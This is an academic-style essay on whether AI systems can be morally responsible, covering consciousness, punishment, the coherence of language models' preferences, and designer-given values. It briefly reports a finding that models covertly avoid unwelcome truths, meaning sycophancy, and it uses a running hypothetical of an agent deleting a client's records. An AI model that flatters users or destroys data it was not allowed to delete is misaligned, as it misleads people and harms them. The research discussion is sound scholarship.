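Part of her case is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. People now argue with language models every day, and the models sometimes change what they do in response. This doesn't undermine her main claim, because a moral zombie would do the same, so her argument now depends mainly on premise 3.

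Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against that premise. Even someone who has never felt pain can know that people in pain want it to stop, that it affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for an agent to know its obligations. People already rely on it, for instance when they judge that harming an octopus is wrong, though they have no idea how an octopus's pain feels. Semler then imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. It is hard to say why its lack of feeling should excuse it.

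The people who worry about octopuses can feel pain themselves, so Véliz can reply that they are extending what they know from their own case. People born unable to feel physical pain are a more useful example, because a man with this condition who breaks someone's arm is surely responsible for it. But he has presumably felt fear and grief, which is some of the experience Véliz requires. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so examples can't settle the question.

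Semler's argument seems stronger on understanding than on valuing. If an agent can follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it in its own words and apply it to new cases, it is hard to see what else understanding would require. Semler says that an unfeeling agent could also value things, since it could want other people to do well, because a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. Véliz would answer that such a state can steer a system to which nothing matters.

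The philosopher Atle Ottesen Søvik argued in 2022 for a more moderate conclusion, that a robot without consciousness could have some degree of moral responsibility. Véliz's objection is easier to answer if responsibility comes in degrees. Perhaps feeling deepens moral understanding but is only part of it. An agent without feelings might then understand enough to be responsible for destroying a client's tax records, where the harm is easy to describe, but not enough to be fully responsible for humiliating her.

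### Punishing what cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither its targeting nor its orders are at fault, and it acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners takes a lot of resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whether we could try the aircraft.

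Sparrow thinks a machine cannot be morally responsible unless it can suffer. He holds that a morally responsible agent must be a fit target of blame, and therefore of punishment, so we must be able to imagine punishing the machine. We could lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that made moral claims on us. If we did these things to an aircraft for dropping a bomb, and later learned that another aircraft had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one. Véliz agrees, and calls the punishment of robots "mere staging".

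This argument applies to accountability but not to answerability, since asking an agent for its reasons needn't hurt it. Accountability also includes the duty to repair harm, which an AI agent could do without suffering, for example by rebuilding a client's records.

Blame also depends less on suffering than Sparrow suggests. Suppose a man takes a drug that permanently removes his capacity to suffer, and then commits a murder. He remembers what pain is like and knows exactly what he is doing. Nobody can make him suffer for it, but most people would presumably still blame him. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If the purpose of praise is to make an agent happy, praising an unfeeling agent achieves nothing, but the agent may still deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and takes seriously the idea that robots could be both responsible and fit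 to be punished.

Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers shows that the capacity to suffer isn't enough for responsibility. Children can suffer, but he thinks they aren't fit subjects of punishment, because they can't fully understand the moral side of what they do and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. A machine that could suffer but lacked this understanding wouldn't be a fit subject of punishment either.

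### Resentment, gratitude and guilt

Punishment is only a small part of how people hold each other responsible. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) drew philosophers' attention to what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. We have these attitudes in response to the good or ill will that people show each other. You may be annoyed if a colleague accidentally spills coffee on your notes, but you will resent her if she does it out of contempt. Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes with the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train, as we might see someone in the grip of a severe delusion.

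Strawson was writing about humans and determinism. He thought people could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether, whatever they came to believe about the causes of behaviour, and did not need to. His account yields a consciousness requirement only if we add a claim about when these attitudes are fitting. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2019) that these attitudes fit only agents who can feel moral emotions themselves. They argue that things must matter to a free agent, and that nothing can matter to a being that never feels satisfaction or disappointment. Someone who resents a colleague often wants her to recognise what she did and feel bad about it, and an unfeeling machine could apologise but could not feel remorse.

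A defender of AI responsibility could answer that we resent disregard, which isn't a feeling. A landlord who never thinks about his tenants' broken heating shows disregard by feeling nothing. But his indifference is offensive partly because he could have cared, and whether an unfeeling system could care is in dispute. Semler grants that the case for unfeeling moral agents won't persuade people whose theory of responsibility centres on emotion, as Strawson's does. Like Sparrow's argument, the argument from resentment mainly concerns accountability. A client can still ask an AI agent why it deleted her invoices, and judge its answer, without resenting it.

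### Does retraining hold a model to account?

Someone who thinks, as Schlick did, that sanctions are justified by their effects on conduct can deny that a responsible agent must be able to suffer. McGeer (2014) reads even Strawson as partly a consequentialist, someone who justifies a practice by its results. On a consequentialist view, suffering is just one way to change human behaviour, and engineers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it instead.

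Suppose the accounting firm reports the lost invoices to the model's developer. The developer trains the model on thousands of similar tasks, and it becomes much less likely to delete clients' records. Doctors might similarly cure a thief by secretly putting a drug in his food. His conduct would improve, but nobody would have held him to account, because the treatment had nothing to do with what he thought of his thefts. The doctors would have taken what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards him. Since the thief is fully conscious, a lack of consciousness can't be the only reason why retraining a model doesn't hold it to account.

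The thief never had a chance to answer. Someone who is called to account can dispute the charge, perhaps by pointing to a note that wrongly said every file had a backup. If she accepts the charge, she can change because she sees what she did wrong. Some ways of correcting an AI agent come closer to calling it to account. The firm could tell the agent what it had done, ask for its explanation, and have it write a rule for future work into its notes. If the agent then also took more care with contracts that nobody had mentioned, it would have responded to a reason. This looks like answerability, and it doesn't require suffering.

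Unlike a prison sentence, which affects the person who committed the crime, retraining may also fail to affect the offender. It changes future copies of the model, but the run that deleted the invoices ended months ago. Retraining affects the offender only if the offender is the model as a whole rather than that one run.

A threat is more like an ordinary sanction because it works through the agent's expectations. If the agent became more careful after learning that someone would audit its work, deterrence would have worked on it. But a dog may also behave better when it expects a scolding, and few people would call it morally responsible. A sanction's effects can show that the sanction is useful, but not that the agent deserves it.

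### When do people blame machines?

Many people connect free will and blame with feeling, at least when they think about imaginary robots. Nahmias and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which the philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked participants to imagine robots that look, talk and act like humans. Some participants read that the robots felt pain, had emotions and consciously deliberated, and others read that they did none of these things. Participants then read about a robot called Sal that found a wallet and either stole or returned it. Those who had read about conscious robots tended to judge Sal free, responsible and deserving of blame or praise, while the others tended not to.

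Nahmias and colleagues followed this with two studies of students at Georgia State University. In the first, 324 students read about either humans or robots that behaved just like humans. The students rated the robots lower than the humans on free will and moral responsibility. Going by the published statistics, the gaps were roughly 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), which are very large. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences gave them higher ratings on both, but they may simply have been more generous to robots in general.

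The second study, with 278 students, dealt with this problem by assigning the descriptions at random. Some students read that the robots really had conscious experiences, and others that they only appeared to. If the groups were about equal in size, the test results imply these differences in favour of the conscious robots:

| What the students rated | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
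|---|---|---|
| Conscious sensations | 0.57 | Yes |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | 0.45 | Yes |
| Moral emotions, such as guilt | 0.32 | Yes |
| Free will | 0.24 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Understanding other minds | 0.19 | No |
| Moral responsibility | 0.11 | No |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.09 | No |

The description had a small effect on judgments of free will and no detectable effect on judgments of responsibility, though a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. Shepherd's clearer result may be due to his wording. His unconscious robots also lacked conscious deliberation, while Nahmias and colleagues told students that theirs processed information well enough to behave exactly as humans do. Shepherd also asked about a particular act by a particular robot, which may make it easier to blame the robot.

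The students' ratings of emotion helped explain the effect on free will. Nahmias and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who are deciding whether an agent is free and responsible look for emotion more than for sensation or reasoning. But the students rated emotion and free will in one questionnaire, so some may have decided that the robots were free and then credited them with feelings. In both studies, it made no detectable difference whether the robots had learned from experience or followed a program. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, by contrast, treat learning from feedback as central to responsibility.

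Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which participants would say that a humanlike robot believed that triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. People may therefore treat a machine as an intentional agent long before they think it has the feelings that make resentment seem appropriate.

The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. The dictionary definitions that Sytsma and Snater collect in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* include being aware of what one is doing and being deliberate. A participant who reads that a robot isn't conscious might conclude that it doesn't know what it is doing, which would excuse it on almost any theory of responsibility. The students in the Georgia studies were also about twenty on average and answered before chatbots became widespread. People who now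 work with AI agents every day might answer differently.

Experiments like these are evidence about the ordinary concept of responsibility, so they matter to philosophers who appeal to common intuitions. They may also help predict how jurors or customers will react when an AI system does harm. But they can't show that people's judgments are correct. Late medieval courts in Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and a survey at the time might have found wide support for the practice, but the pigs weren't morally responsible. Strawson's account gives more weight to what people actually feel, but it also allows that those feelings can be mistaken, as they would be if you resented your colleague for spilling the coffee by accident.

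### The critique from Sharif University

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran use this research against List. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three levels:

- Functional autonomy: the system pursues fixed ends flexibly, without human intervention at the time.
- Strong free will: it can also revise its ultimate ends in light of its values.
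- Moral responsibility: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

The critique places driverless cars and language models at the first level, and holds that List's three conditions describe only that level. On its account, the second level requires consciousness, because an agent can revise its ultimate ends in light of its values only if it cares about those values, and caring requires feelings, including moral emotions such as guilt and pride.

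This is close to Véliz's premise that only feeling beings can value anything, and it faces the same questions. The experiments give it limited support. Nahmias and colleagues found only a small effect of consciousness on judgments of free will, and even a large effect would have been evidence only about what people believe. Another objection in the critique is that List treats descriptions of an agent's goals as convenient summaries without causal force. That reading is hard to reconcile with his condition of causal control.

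Another objection is that List's view encourages "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers avoid blame by saying that the system made the decision. The danger is real, but it isn't evidence that the system lacks free will. List's view doesn't excuse developers either, because he denies that free will is enough for responsibility. The most useful part of the critique may be the requirement that a system be able to revise its ultimate ends. Researchers could look for that ability without first deciding whether the system feels anything.

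### No agreed test

If responsibility requires consciousness, we need a way to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and researchers have no agreed test. We rely heavily on behaviour to judge whether people and animals are conscious. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* asks how far we should do so with language models, whose sophisticated behaviour derives from our own. Human writing is full of apologies, so a model trained on it might well write that it feels terrible about the invoices whether or not it feels anything. Its developer could also train it to say the opposite.

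Examining an AI system's internal workings doesn't settle whether it is conscious, because the same system could count as conscious on one theory of consciousness and not on another. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when a system makes the state's content available to many specialised processes at once, which a suitably designed program might do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, and its leading supporters deny that ordinary digital computers could have much consciousness, whatever program they run.

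Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who claim that algorithms feel, and remarks that she can't prove that rocks don't. She accepts that caution may be appropriate if machines become very similar to us. If Sparrow is right about punishment, people who wrongly believe that a system can suffer won't be punishing anyone when they try to punish it. Those who make the opposite mistake may seriously injure a system they only mean to correct. The accounting firm can test whether its agent responds to a client's interests, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the agent feels anything.

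## Do responsible agents need values, and do AI systems have them?

Few philosophers would deny premise 4, that whatever is morally responsible has values. Philosophers disagree about how responsibility and values are connected, especially about which comes first. The order matters because the three-step argument starts from intelligence and is supposed to reach values only at the end.

### Which comes first?

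Kant connected responsibility and values through freedom. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he reasoned that a will is a kind of cause and that causes follow laws, so a free will must follow a law too. If that law came from outside the will, for example from a craving, the will would not be free, so it must give itself the law. Kant thought that a law independent of every particular desire could require only that we act on principles we could will everyone to adopt, and this is his moral law. He concluded that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same".

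Henry Sidgwick objected in 1888 that this seems to excuse every wrongdoer, since a thief who breaks the moral law would not be acting freely. Kant can answer that the thief is still under the moral law, just as a speeding driver is still subject to the speed limit. The step from a law of one's own to the moral law is harder to defend. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, holds that people bind themselves through their ideas of who they are. G. A. Cohen replied in 1996 that a Mafioso does this too, and may keep to a code of loyalty and revenge even when he suffers greatly for it. Kant's reasoning therefore supports the claim that responsible agents have principles better than the claim that those principles are moral.

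Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people give things value by choosing them, so nobody can choose without acquiring values. On this view premise 4 is true, but a person's next choice could replace the values acquired through the last one. In a 1945 lecture, Sartre described a student in occupied France who couldn't decide whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre thought that no moral theory could settle the matter, and told him that he was free and had to choose. Charles Taylor pointed out in 1976 that the student was torn only because his mother and his country already mattered to him. If values came only from choosing, he could have escaped the dilemma by deciding that one of them didn't count.

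Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson start from what the agent already endorses. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it. The other, a "wanton" in Frankfurt's term, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. For Frankfurt, an action is a person's own when it comes from a desire that he wants to act on, so a wanton has no actions of his own in this sense. Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and that someone could be a wanton about those too. He thought an agent's own point of view is made up of judgments about what is worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in hitting him, so the urge doesn't express his values.

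On Watson's view, an agent is responsible for the actions that express its values, because expressing its values makes them its own. This reverses the order of the three-step argument, which infers values from responsibility. Premise 4 is still true, but we can't learn anything new from it, because to show that the accounting agent is responsible for deleting the invoices, we would first need other evidence that it has values. Watson later conceded that people sometimes willingly act against what they value, so a responsible agent may need to have values without acting on them every time.

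Ruth Chang's work on hard choices combines parts of Sartre's view and Watson's. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Often it doesn't, so Chang concludes that the two careers are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. She thinks the woman can then commit herself to one, and that the commitment gives her a new reason. Her existing values ruled out most careers, so she isn't creating values from nothing, as Sartre's student seems to. If Chang is right, an agent needs some values to face a hard choice, and partly forms its later values by making one.

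### Bad values and strange goals

A loan shark who values profit above his borrowers' safety is responsible when he has one of them beaten. On Watson's account, this is partly because the beating expresses his values. Evidence that an AI system had bad values would therefore be no reason to excuse it.

Intelligence may do little to improve an agent's values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A very capable machine might have making paperclips as its final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for almost any goal.

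Moral rationalists object that some goals are contrary to reason. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake, yet his preference seems irrational. If moral truths are truths of reason, and if anyone who fully grasps them is motivated to act on them, a sufficiently rational machine would stop making paperclips once it understood how this harmed people.

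Bostrom answers that his use of "intelligence" doesn't include this kind of rationality, so a machine could be intelligent in his sense and still have irrational goals. A rationalist could reply that a mind able to do physics and philosophy is unlikely to miss only the moral reasons. That is plausible, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is only about what is possible. For the same reason, we can't use his thesis to predict which goals language models will have, given that they learn from human writing.

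Bostrom's thesis is also about goals, and a goal needn't be a value. The paperclip machine has a goal that determines everything it does, but it may have no standpoint from which to judge whether paperclips are worth making.

### Telling a value from a target

A thermostat set to 20°C has a target, and nobody thinks it values warmth. Four tests help to separate values from targets:

- Stability: a value guides the agent in different settings, however other people word the question.
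- Trade-offs: when two things the agent cares about conflict, the value helps to decide between them in an orderly way.
- Self-criticism: the agent can find fault with its own desires in the light of the value, and sometimes acts differently as a result.
- Cost: the agent gives up something else that it wants for the sake of the value.

The thermostat passes only the first test. A chess program does better because it weighs material against position and will give up its queen to win, which arguably counts as making a sacrifice. But it can't evaluate whether winning matters. Self-criticism is therefore the most useful of the four tests for distinguishing a value from a sophisticated target, and it corresponds to what Frankfurt's wanton lacks.

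Researchers studying values in AI systems have mostly looked at stability and trade-offs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, defines a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure that shows in its judgments across different contexts. A system could have values in this sense without being able to criticise any of its desires.

### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

If an agent's values settle its trade-offs, we should be able to rank the outcomes it chooses between. Suppose an AI agent must choose between two of these results at a time:

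- A: it meets the deadline
- B: it keeps all the client's data
- C: it stays within the budget

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single ranking can represent these preferences. If we gave better results higher numbers, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Someone could also exploit the agent. If it starts with C and will pay €1 for each exchange it prefers, it will swap C for B, B for A, and A for C. It then has C again but has lost €3.

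Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

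Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer differently when someone repeats a question, an outcome *x* gets an average utility μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the function that converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average of 2, *y* has an average of 1 and both spreads are 1, the distance is 1 divided by 1.41, or 0.71, and the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also had some bearing on open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

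Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The results are good evidence that the models' choices are orderly, but order isn't enough for values. An insurer's pricing formula is perfectly consistent but has no values. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then matched the targets closely. Its choices would have been about equally orderly whichever level the researchers had picked.

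A ranking that fits one set of answers may also not fit the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should normally also prefer an improved A to B. They turned outcomes from the earlier study into 100 "ladders" of seven steps, each more desirable than the last in one respect. A ladder about free speech, for instance, might run from a right to protest with a police permit to a right to protest anywhere without notice. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, which gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. A sequence passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

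Across 16 model configurations, just under 60% of sequences passed, although the models correctly identified the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time. Letting GPT-5.4 Nano reason first raised its pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%, but larger models weren't reliably more coherent than smaller ones. These results fit poorly with Mazeika and colleagues' account, in which coherence grows with scale.

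The strict pass rate is hard to interpret, though. One small dip makes a sequence fail even if it rises overall, as most did. A flat sequence also passes, so a model that always chose the ladder's outcome, regardless of the improvements, would score 100%. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which with reasoning on had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend (58%).

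Another reason for caution is that some of the failures may reflect what Chang calls hard choices, and not a lack of values. In a hard choice, A and B are on a par, and a slightly improved A may still be on a par with B, so someone could reasonably pick A over B and then B over the improved A. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom, where hard choices are presumably more common. But on Chang's view, people resolve a hard choice by committing themselves to one side, and a model that switches sides when its chosen option improves hasn't made that commitment.

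### Do the rankings survive a change of setting?

Some apparent values depend on how researchers ask the question. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives from 11 countries. It favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral point, but answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

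The two results are compatible. A hiring manager may sincerely say that he treats all applicants alike and still favour some when he has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. But a standing commitment to Japanese lives should have shown up at least once when the model was free to express it, so the forced choices look more like a habit for breaking ties.

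Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 opinion questions in different formats, for example with the answers in reverse order or with numbers instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the format often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human averages of 15 countries. How much this matters depends on the subject. Someone whose opinion of a government policy changed with the order of the answers would seem to have no settled opinion on it, but she might still have firm views about cruelty.

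A change of task is a more realistic test than a change of format, because people use the same model for many kinds of work. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 would mean identical rankings). The finer judgments were much less stable:

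| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between at least two settings | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate between two outcomes, divided by the smallest (median) | 2.47 |
| The same ratio for money against a human life (median) | about 1.9 |

The models reliably put saving a life above receiving money, but the amount of money they treated as worth a life nearly doubled from one kind of writing to another. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but in the neutral setting it did so for none.

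People's judgments about lives also shift with wording. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose a health programme that would save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. We can still conclude that these people valued life, but that their values don't fix an exact answer to every question. The same may be true of the models, since their broad rankings are stable but their exchange rates are not. Trhlik and colleagues also point out that a model may be adapting to what it thinks the user wants from a Reddit post. A model could do this without changing its values, just as a speechwriter can write for different clients without changing her own politics.

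The comparison with a speechwriter works only if the model has some values of its own. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how far prompts could shift the values that ten models express. Its dilemmas set the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, against one another. When a prompt asked a model to argue as someone who favoured a value, its answers moved towards that value, and when the role opposed the value, they moved away. This held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When the researchers told two of the models to treat a single value as supreme, that value ranked first every time, even when it was power or pleasure.

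The models were less pliable when a different prompt invited them to criticise a value. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored their answers from −2 for criticism to +2 for endorsement. Six values, including achievement and tradition, scored negative for all ten models. Self-direction (independence of thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) did not score negative for any model, and averaged +0.57 and +0.79 respectively. These two are the best candidates for values that models keep when a user pushes against them. Even so, most models gave self-direction a lower priority when the prompt described an emergency that needed an immediate decision. This may be reasonable, as people also accept limits on freedom in an emergency, or it may show that the models' support for freedom was mostly verbal.

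Much of this consistency may come from the later stages of training. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that in models trained only to predict text, the values in short answers were very weakly correlated with those in long ones. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, the one model of this kind passed only 10.1% of the time, while a further trained version of it passed more than 70%. The later training therefore seems to do more than teach models to sound polite. (Whether values that a developer trained into a model can be the model's own is the subject of the next section.)

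### A preference the model might disown

Most of these experiments record what models say they would choose, and stated preferences often differ from behaviour, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long. For the same amount of text, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

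In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings, which means that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over one where the truth was easy to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to tell the user the truth instead of flattering them.

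Wang and colleagues don't claim that these preferences are values. A dislike of sorting words is more like a taste. But an agent who valued honesty might disown a preference for avoiding unwelcome truths, as a smoker may disown her craving. That preference could also come from a different value, such as tact, so we can't assume that the model is failing by its own standards.

Researchers could use this preference to test for self-criticism. They could show a model the record of its choices, ask whether it approves of them, and then offer it new pairs of questions. If it said it ought to face unwelcome questions and then chose more of them, its behaviour would have moved closer to a value. But it might only be taking the record as a hint about what the researchers want. To check, they could show another copy its harmless preference for metaphors over sorting. If that copy "corrected" its preference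 just as readily, the first result would be evidence of compliance rather than honesty.

A model could also criticise a desire but fail to overcome it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict still takes the drug, but he might ask a friend to lock it away. Researchers could similarly let the model have a program choose its questions at random. A model that wanted to answer honestly but kept avoiding hard questions would have a reason to accept, while a wanton wouldn't care whether the program chose.

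### Paying a price

Wang and colleagues' models acted on their choices, but gave up very little to do so. Two other studies, which Wang and colleagues summarise, came closer to testing whether models would give up something that mattered to them. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) put models in an artificial game in which earning the most points carried a penalty, such as being shut down. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they preferred as rewards for better work, and found no reliable effect. This is some evidence that the models didn't care about those rewards, but they may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed that anyone would deliver the rewards.

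An AI agent with a deadline offers a cleaner test, because it is already working to finish on time. The accounting firm could repeat the earlier test of swapping the invoices for duplicates or court papers, and this time tell its agent how long saving the files would delay the transfer. An agent that gave weight to the client's interests should accept a longer delay for the court papers than for the duplicates. If it deleted both as soon as they threatened the deadline, anything it had written about protecting her data would count for very little. Véliz would say that missing a deadline is no real sacrifice for something that can't feel disappointed, but the firm would still learn whether the agent puts anything above finishing its task.

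## Does it matter who gave a system its values?

Suppose the accounting agent accepts a long delay to save the client's court papers. A critic could say that the credit belongs to the company that trained it. On this view, the developers decided that the model should protect clients' interests and adjusted the network until it did, so they are responsible for both its good and bad deeds. If the critic is right, an AI system could have choice, moral understanding and stable values without being responsible for anything.

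Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, develop this objection in detail. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that even robots with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of their history. (Autonomy here means governing oneself, whereas engineers use the word to mean working without an operator.) Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), explains why they don't rest their case on a missing capacity. Sceptics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Better engineering can't answer the argument from history, which holds that a robot lacks autonomy because it was engineered.

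Hakli and Mäkelä's main example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean can't persuade Beth to work harder, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as Ann does and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are more like Beth.

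Unlike Beth, however, a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä reply with another of Mele's ideas, that an attitude is "compelled" if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. A devil could create an agent that had compelled attitudes from its first moment. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a learning robot is in the same situation, because it needs some goal, such as maximising a reward, before it can learn anything. Its engineers supply the goal, the robot can't get rid of it, and the goal guides everything the robot learns later.

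This doesn't fit language models well, since a finished model normally runs without any rewards and may not want them at all. If it wants anything, it wants what training left it wanting, and we would have to find out whether it can give that up. Hakli and Mäkelä's reasoning also implies that a great deal of human character is compelled. Babies like sweetness and company and dislike pain. They didn't arrange this and can't stop, and these likes and dislikes guide much of what they learn. Hakli and Mäkelä can't answer that nobody programmed the babies, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it.

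### Goals that belong to someone else

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Elena Popa argues that an AI system's goals belong to the people who design and approve it. She accepts that such a system can be an agent in a minimal sense, as something distinct from its surroundings that acts by itself according to a goal or norm, but she thinks it sets only sub-goals. In her example, an app that monitors mental health learns which messages are warning signs and decides when to suggest a helpline. But its designers decided that it should encourage people to seek help and overestimate the danger when it is unsure. If the app wrongly concludes that a user has recovered, Popa attributes the failure to its programming or training.

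Animals are different, in her view, because we can explain their behavior by survival and reproduction, which nobody set as goals for them. Even artificial organisms that bred wouldn't have reproduction as their own goal if scientists let them breed only because it was cheaper than building each generation.

Popa is right that we often can't understand a system's failure without knowing what its designers wanted. But the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. A couple may have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and if the child grows up to love farming, the goal is hers as well as theirs. Human goals also don't explain the deletion of the invoices well, since neither the firm nor the developer wanted them gone. Popa could compare this to her example of a toy robot that runs into a child. She says the robot was meant to entertain but broke a background norm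 of safety that its designers should have allowed for. This gives the designers something to answer for, but it doesn't show that they alone are responsible.

### Plum and Ernie

Philosophers use stories about manipulated people to test theories of responsibility, and some of the stories resemble the making of an AI system. In 2001 Derk Pereboom described four versions of a murder, in each of which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

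- Case 1: neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment.
- Case 2: neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
- Case 3: his family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
- Case 4: nobody manipulated him, but physical causes that existed before his birth determined his character and his decision.

Plum can respond to moral reasons in every case, and no irresistible desire drives him. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If so, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and nobody is responsible in a deterministic world. Training a language model seems to fall somewhere between Case 2 and Case 3.

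In Mele's story, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe, so she can put together a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think the matter over rationally and bring the event about. Ernie has excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him after his conception. Is he responsible for what he does?

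On structural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Watson's theories of endorsement, responsibility depends only on the agent's present make-up. If Plum and Ernie now have the right relation to their desires and values, they are responsible, no matter who arranged it. Frankfurt sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. On these theories, an AI system isn't excused merely because someone made it, though it may lack the make-up that responsibility requires. These theories also imply that Beth is responsible, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

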